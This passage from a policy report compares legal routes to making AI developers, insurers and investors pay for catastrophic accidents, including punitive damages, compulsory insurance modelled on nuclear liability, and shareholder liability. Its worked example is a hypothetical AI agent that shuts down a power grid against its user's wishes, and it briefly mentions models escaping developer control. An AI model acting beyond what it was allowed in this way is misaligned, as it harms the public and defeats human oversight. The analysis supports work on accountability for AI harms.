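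1. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million.
2. The jury finds that using this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion.
3. The developer and the firm that used the system pay that $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million per participant.

Weil acknowledges two legal obstacles. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are many times the compensation, and here the multiple is 200. State courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but the multiple is harder to defend because the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy the Constitution.

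A $2 billion punitive award would also be too small if there was only a 10 percent chance that the system would fail in this smaller way and end up in court. The firms would have expected to pay $200 million, so the jury would have to award $20 billion to make them face the full risk. An award that large could bankrupt a developer, which is the problem Weil's rule is meant to avoid.

Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil therefore proposes basing punitive damages mainly on accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. A jury would then have to judge whether an accident meets that condition, as well as the size of the risk.

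Weil would add an insurance requirement that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy the model unless it found an affordable policy or persuaded its investors to put up enough capital instead. An earlier paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024), also proposed paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

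Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability could keep beneficial models off the market also applies to individual abilities of a model. If users asked for code that could either defend or attack a computer network, a strictly liable developer would have to pay for the damage from any attacks, and might make the model refuse all such requests. Weil would reward beneficial AI with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would still leave the developer with the same reason to refuse, and that a government would struggle to run a separate subsidy for every useful ability.

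This objection is convincing when people misuse a model, but less so when an agent malfunctions, for example by shutting down a power grid that its user wanted to keep running. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully written strict liability rule for such malfunctions would largely avoid the problem, but thinks negligence law can achieve much the same result.

### Negligence with a malfunction rule

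In an ordinary negligence case, the victims must produce evidence that the developer was careless, such as an expert's opinion that it should have run another test. Ramakrishnan would let them skip this step if they could show that the model had clearly malfunctioned. The case would then go to a jury, which could, but would not have to, find the developer negligent based on the model's behavior alone. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

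Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction. The first covers behavior that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, which would probably include an agent disabling a power grid on its own initiative. The second covers behavior that violates a clear expectation of safety, such as a pharmacy's chatbot confusing milligrams with micrograms.

The rule would also help victims who cannot find an expert witness. Many people who understand frontier models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them, and independent testers depend on developers for access to the models. Few people in either group may want to testify against a developer.

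The malfunction rule could lead a developer rich enough to pay for the whole power-grid accident to buy the safeguard. If the rule let victims prove fault after three in five accidents instead of one in five, the safeguard would save the developer $300 million instead of $100 million and be worth buying. The rule would not increase the amount a poor developer could lose.

Weil's best reply is that some failures come from behavior that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. If no reasonable precaution would have stopped the accident, the developer did not neglect one. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be negligent, as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. That is sound law, but jurors may find it easier to say that a company skipped a test than that it should not have released a model used by millions of people.

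*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) reports that another critic, Kevin Frazier, thinks it is too early to rely on tort law because AI norms are still forming. The malfunction rule partly avoids this problem, since a jury can recognize that an agent should not attack a power grid even if there is no established standard for testing models.

The rule is less useful for determining which firm was careless. If the pharmacy's own instructions contributed to the wrong dose, no one could tell from the chatbot's answer whether Anthropic or the pharmacy was at fault. Ramakrishnan would also allow claims against other firms, including a cloud company that kept running a model while recklessly disregarding strong evidence that it was regularly harming people in a particular way. But the law might require gross negligence or recklessness for firms other than the developer, so a host that never looked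 for evidence of harm would still be fairly safe.

### Channeling and the Price-Anderson Act

*Channeling* puts all the liability for an accident on one firm and requires that firm to carry insurance. The main American model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed because companies were unwilling to build nuclear power plants if one accident could ruin them. Money for victims comes in layers:

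1. The operator must have $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With about 95 reactors, this raises roughly $15 billion.
3. The operator's liability stops there, at about $16 billion in total including a surcharge, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

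The United States channels liability through insurance. Victims can still sue a company that supplied a faulty part, but the operator's insurance pays on the supplier's behalf. Many other countries let victims sue only the operator. The upper layer of the American system has never been tested. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the private cover available at the time.

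*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts this system to AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The law would cap their liability and require them to carry insurance, and no other firm would be liable to the victims. Trout argues that a cap much above $200 billion would probably make developers less active but not more careful.

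Compulsory insurance also deals with overconfidence. The developer most willing to build a dangerous model may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurance would make that developer pay for the risk immediately, through the premium, however small it believed the risk to be.

Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators, as they do in the nuclear industry, where they inspect plants and recommend improvements. Nuclear companies also inspect one another through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's top executives lost their jobs.

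A later paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), concludes that a lack of assets is not the most important problem for insurance to address, because the largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion claim. Trout argues that insurance could do more to counter the race for customers and each developer's tendency to underfund safety research because its competitors share the benefit. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which could gain from compulsory insurance but did not fund the research.

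Trout proposes requiring only a few frontier developers to carry insurance, each with at least about $2 billion of cover, and only against specified catastrophes. They could not use a "pure captive", an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company and has little reason to challenge it. Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then lose money when another had an accident, so all would have reason to share safety research and insist on precautions. If the developers could not agree, the government could force insurance companies to create a joint pool instead.

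### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act, which caps liability for nuclear accidents, as a model for AI because engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely and regulators can write down the rules, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Weil therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the cost of the worst accidents, which a cap would pass to the public.

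Trout replies that a firm's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap above those assets, with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake. That is true of a developer with $10 billion in assets and a $20 billion cap, but if the developer had $100 billion, the same cap would protect $80 billion of its assets from claims. To avoid this, a legislature would have to set the cap above the richest developer's assets, and insurers might not cover that much.

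AI accidents are also hard to define. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident" and how much cover incidents of different severity need. Instruments can detect a release of radiation, but it may be unclear whether a power failure was caused by an AI agent, a faulty switch or both.

The risks of AI are also harder to spread than those of nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) accepts that AI lacks the central control and physical limits of nuclear weapons, and argues that civilian nuclear power is the closer parallel. But power plants also have physical limits. An accident at one reactor does not normally damage the others, while a flaw in a model may affect every copy at once. The nuclear industry can also divide a $15 billion bill among about 95 reactors, whereas five AI developers would have to pay $3 billion each.

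Channeling would settle most of the legal uncertainty for cloud hosts by excusing them from liability. That makes sense for a company that only rents out servers, but it would also excuse AWS if its reviewers saw an agent preparing an attack on the power grid and did nothing. An exception for firms that ignore a known danger would fix this, but it would remove some of the certainty that makes channeling attractive to insurers.

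### What insurers will cover

Trout finds that business insurance policies probably cover many small AI accidents because most do not mention AI. But Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. By contrast, insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from chatbot errors in 2025 through a startup called Armilla.

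Cover for catastrophes is much scarcer. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The last exclusion would apply to the power-grid accident, regardless of the policy's terms on AI.

The available insurance limits are also far too low. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.6 percent of the losses from the power-grid accident.

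Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical cyber insurance. Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million unless the government intervenes. The most cover any company can buy for any kind of risk seems to be about $20 billion.

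### Channeling and the power-grid accident

Now suppose the law makes the developer solely liable for the power-grid accident and requires insurance. The table assumes that the insurer charges a premium exactly equal to the loss it expects and can see whether the developer has installed the safeguard. The developer has $10 billion of its own.

| Rule | Premium without safeguard | Premium with safeguard | Developer saves, before paying for the safeguard | Worth $200 million? |
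|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$50 billion of insurance** | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |
| **$20 billion of insurance, liability capped at $20 billion** | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million | Breaks even |
| **$20 billion of insurance, no cap** | $400 million | $200 million | $300 million | Yes |
| **$2 billion of insurance, no cap** | $40 million | $20 million | $120 million | No |

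The saving in the last two rows includes $100 million because the developer could still lose its own $10 billion. Full insurance gives the developer the right incentive but is the least realistic option, because it would require two and a half times the most cover that Trout thinks insurers can provide. Even if insurers could provide that much, a premium of 6 to 10 percent would be $3 billion to $5 billion, several times the expected loss.

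The result also depends on whether the insurer can check for the safeguard. If it could not, a fully insured developer would pay the same premium either way and save nothing by installing it, whereas an uninsured developer would save $100 million. Compulsory insurance solves the problem of developers having too few assets to cover damages, but it can worsen the problem of insurers not knowing what precautions developers take.

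Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to calculate each developer's risk, as they have with cybersecurity. But an insurer can refuse cover unless the developer takes a particular precaution, just as cyber insurers require customers to use two-factor authentication. Under the $2 billion rule, such a condition would achieve more than the premium. The insurer would still need enough access to the model to check that the safeguard worked.

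### Making shareholders pay

None of these rules would make Amazon or Google pay as investors. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), by the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, proposes that if a company cannot pay the people it has injured, each shareholder should pay part of the shortfall in proportion to its shares. Someone with 1 percent of the shares would owe 1 percent of the unpaid claims, even if other shareholders could not pay theirs.

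The argument for pro rata shareholder liability rests on a difference between lenders and victims. A bank knows it cannot collect from a company's shareholders and can charge more interest for that risk, but people who lose power in a blackout never agreed to limited liability and receive nothing for bearing the risk. Pro rata liability would also let shares keep trading normally, because what a buyer might owe would not depend on how rich the other shareholders were.

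In the power-grid accident, the developer's $10 billion leaves $40 billion unpaid. If its ownership matched the stakes expected in Anthropic after its listing, the bill would be:

| Shareholder | Share of company | Payment | Saved by the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | 14.7% | $5.88 billion | $58.8 million |
| **Google** | 13.7% | $5.48 billion | $54.8 million |
| **Everyone else** | 71.6% | $28.64 billion | $286.4 million |
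| **Total** | 100% | $40 billion | $400 million |

None of the individually named shareholders in the table would buy the safeguard alone. But the company's board can buy it with company money on behalf of all shareholders, so they do not have to organize a collection. The safeguard would save the shareholders $400 million and the company another $100 million, leaving shareholders $300 million better off after paying for it. Pro rata liability would therefore reduce free riding and bring in more assets.

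It would work less well if the owners with the most to lose had no control, as at Anthropic, where the founders hold most of the votes and Amazon and Google generally have none. If much of the founders' wealth was in Anthropic shares, a ruinous accident would leave them little to pay with. Pressure would have to come through the market, where investors would pay less for shares in a careless developer, making it more expensive for the developer to raise money.

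Collecting from shareholders could be difficult. Janet Cooper Alexander, another law professor, pointed out in 1992 that a state court often has no power over people who live elsewhere and have done nothing but buy shares. Victims could easily find Amazon and Google, but the two companies would pay only $11.4 billion in total. With the developer's own $10 billion, that would cover about 43 percent of the damage.

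Investors could also avoid the rule. Joseph Grundfest argued the same year that shares would move to people whom courts could not reach, while other investors would use different contracts to get the same profits. At the end of September 2026, before Anthropic's listing, about 61 percent of the value of Amazon's holdings in the company was in convertible notes, which are legally debt. If only shareholders were liable, an investor could easily avoid liability by holding such notes during the most dangerous period and converting them later. A workable rule would have to cover notes that give their holder a shareholder's gains.

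Investors might also sell their shares as soon as they heard of an accident, to avoid liability. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims filed their claims or when managers first knew that claims were very likely, whichever came first. An investor who sold before then would not be liable, even if the dangerous decision was already years old.

Unlike liability for aiding and abetting, pro rata liability does not depend on what the investor knew, so an investor could not avoid it by staying ignorant and would not owe more for having asked about safety tests.

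### Softer duties for investors

A minimum capital rule would require a developer to hold a certain amount of money before releasing a model. Its investors would probably have to supply that money, so they would contribute in advance instead of being held liable after an accident. In the power-grid example, the minimum would have to be somewhat above the $20 billion at which the developer breaks even on the safeguard. The rule needs no insurer and no estimate of each model's risk. But it would keep out small developers, including careful ones, and Trout objects that it would provide no outside inspector. Victims would also need a claim on the money ahead of lenders and suppliers, or it might be gone by the time a court ruled.

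Regulators could extend disclosure rules for public companies to failed safety tests and to incidents in which a model escapes its developer's control. American companies that sell shares to the public must already describe their main risks, and since 2023 they have had to report a serious cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The extended rule would need its own definition of what to report, because an accident that ruins a few hundred people may not matter financially to a company as large as Anthropic. It would also not cover developers that have not sold securities to the public.

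The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, asks companies to carry out due diligence in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. This means looking for harm connected with their business, trying to prevent it, checking whether the effort worked and reporting the results. The guidance covers companies throughout the AI supply chain, not only developers. It builds on the OECD's general guidelines for multinational companies, which also apply to investors. In 2017 the OECD advised institutional investors that even a minority shareholding is a business relationship that calls for due diligence.

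Amazon's lack of votes would therefore not excuse it from examining Anthropic's safety record, asking for changes and considering whether to keep investing. But the guidelines are voluntary. Governments that follow them provide offices that take complaints about companies and can mediate, but cannot impose fines. An investor that investigated and found a serious danger might also create evidence for an aiding-and-abetting claim if it kept funding the developer. The duty would be more attractive if the law protected investors who acted on what they found.

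### Regulation before release

Liability and insurance influence a developer through what it expects to pay. A regulator could instead require a safeguard before release. That would work even if the developer had little money, victims could not prove fault and no other firm would contribute. But the regulator would have to know about the danger and be able to check the safeguard.

Ramakrishnan considers such regulation urgent because no change to liability law would fully remove developers' temptation to avoid investigating risks. In September 2024, Ramakrishnan suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. By 2026, Ramakrishnan thought these abilities were emerging and that independent experts or officials needed legal power to check developers' work before anyone was harmed.

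Some changes to liability could support those checks. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making developers pay extra damages if they harm people without having hired independent investigators, and holding their directors and officers personally liable after a catastrophe. Personal liability would be useful when a company is close to bankruptcy, because directors could still lose their own money even if the company had none left.

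Weil prefers to rely mainly on liability because regulators know less about frontier models than developers do. Regulators will make some rules too strict and others too weak, and rules based on existing methods give developers little reason to invent better ones. A jury also knows more than a regulator did before release, because it has learned how the model failed. This knowledge helps much less if the first failure costs $50 billion. Weil accepts direct regulation where liability works badly, such as in protecting models from foreign governments' hackers. Compulsory insurance would also be a regulatory condition of release.

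Regulation and liability are compatible. The SAFE AI Act draft, for example, combines government testing with liability to third parties. A regulator can require known precautions, while liability gives the developer a reason to look for additional ones and gives victims a legal claim if the precautions fail.

| Proposal | Firm reached | Failure cured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict liability with punitive damages** | Mainly the developer | Unclear fault; too few assets, if smaller accidents come first | Juries must estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen |
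| **Negligence with a malfunction rule** | Mainly the developer | Unclear fault | Adds no assets and may not show which firm was careless |
| **Channeling with compulsory insurance** | Developer and its insurer | Too few assets and unclear fault; free riding on safety research, if developers form a mutual | Insurers offer too little cover, and hosts lose their reason to check |
| **Pro rata shareholder liability** | Shareholders, including Amazon and Google | Too few assets; free riding among shareholders | Hard to collect and easy to avoid |
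| **Minimum capital** | Developer, and investors indirectly | Too few assets | Keeps out small developers and provides no inspector |
| **Disclosure in securities filings** | Developers with public securities | Hidden information | Reports what matters to investors, not to victims |
| **OECD due diligence** | Firms throughout the supply chain, including investors | Hidden information | Voluntary |
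| **Regulation before release** | Mainly the developer | All four, for dangers the regulator knows about | The regulator may know less than the developer |
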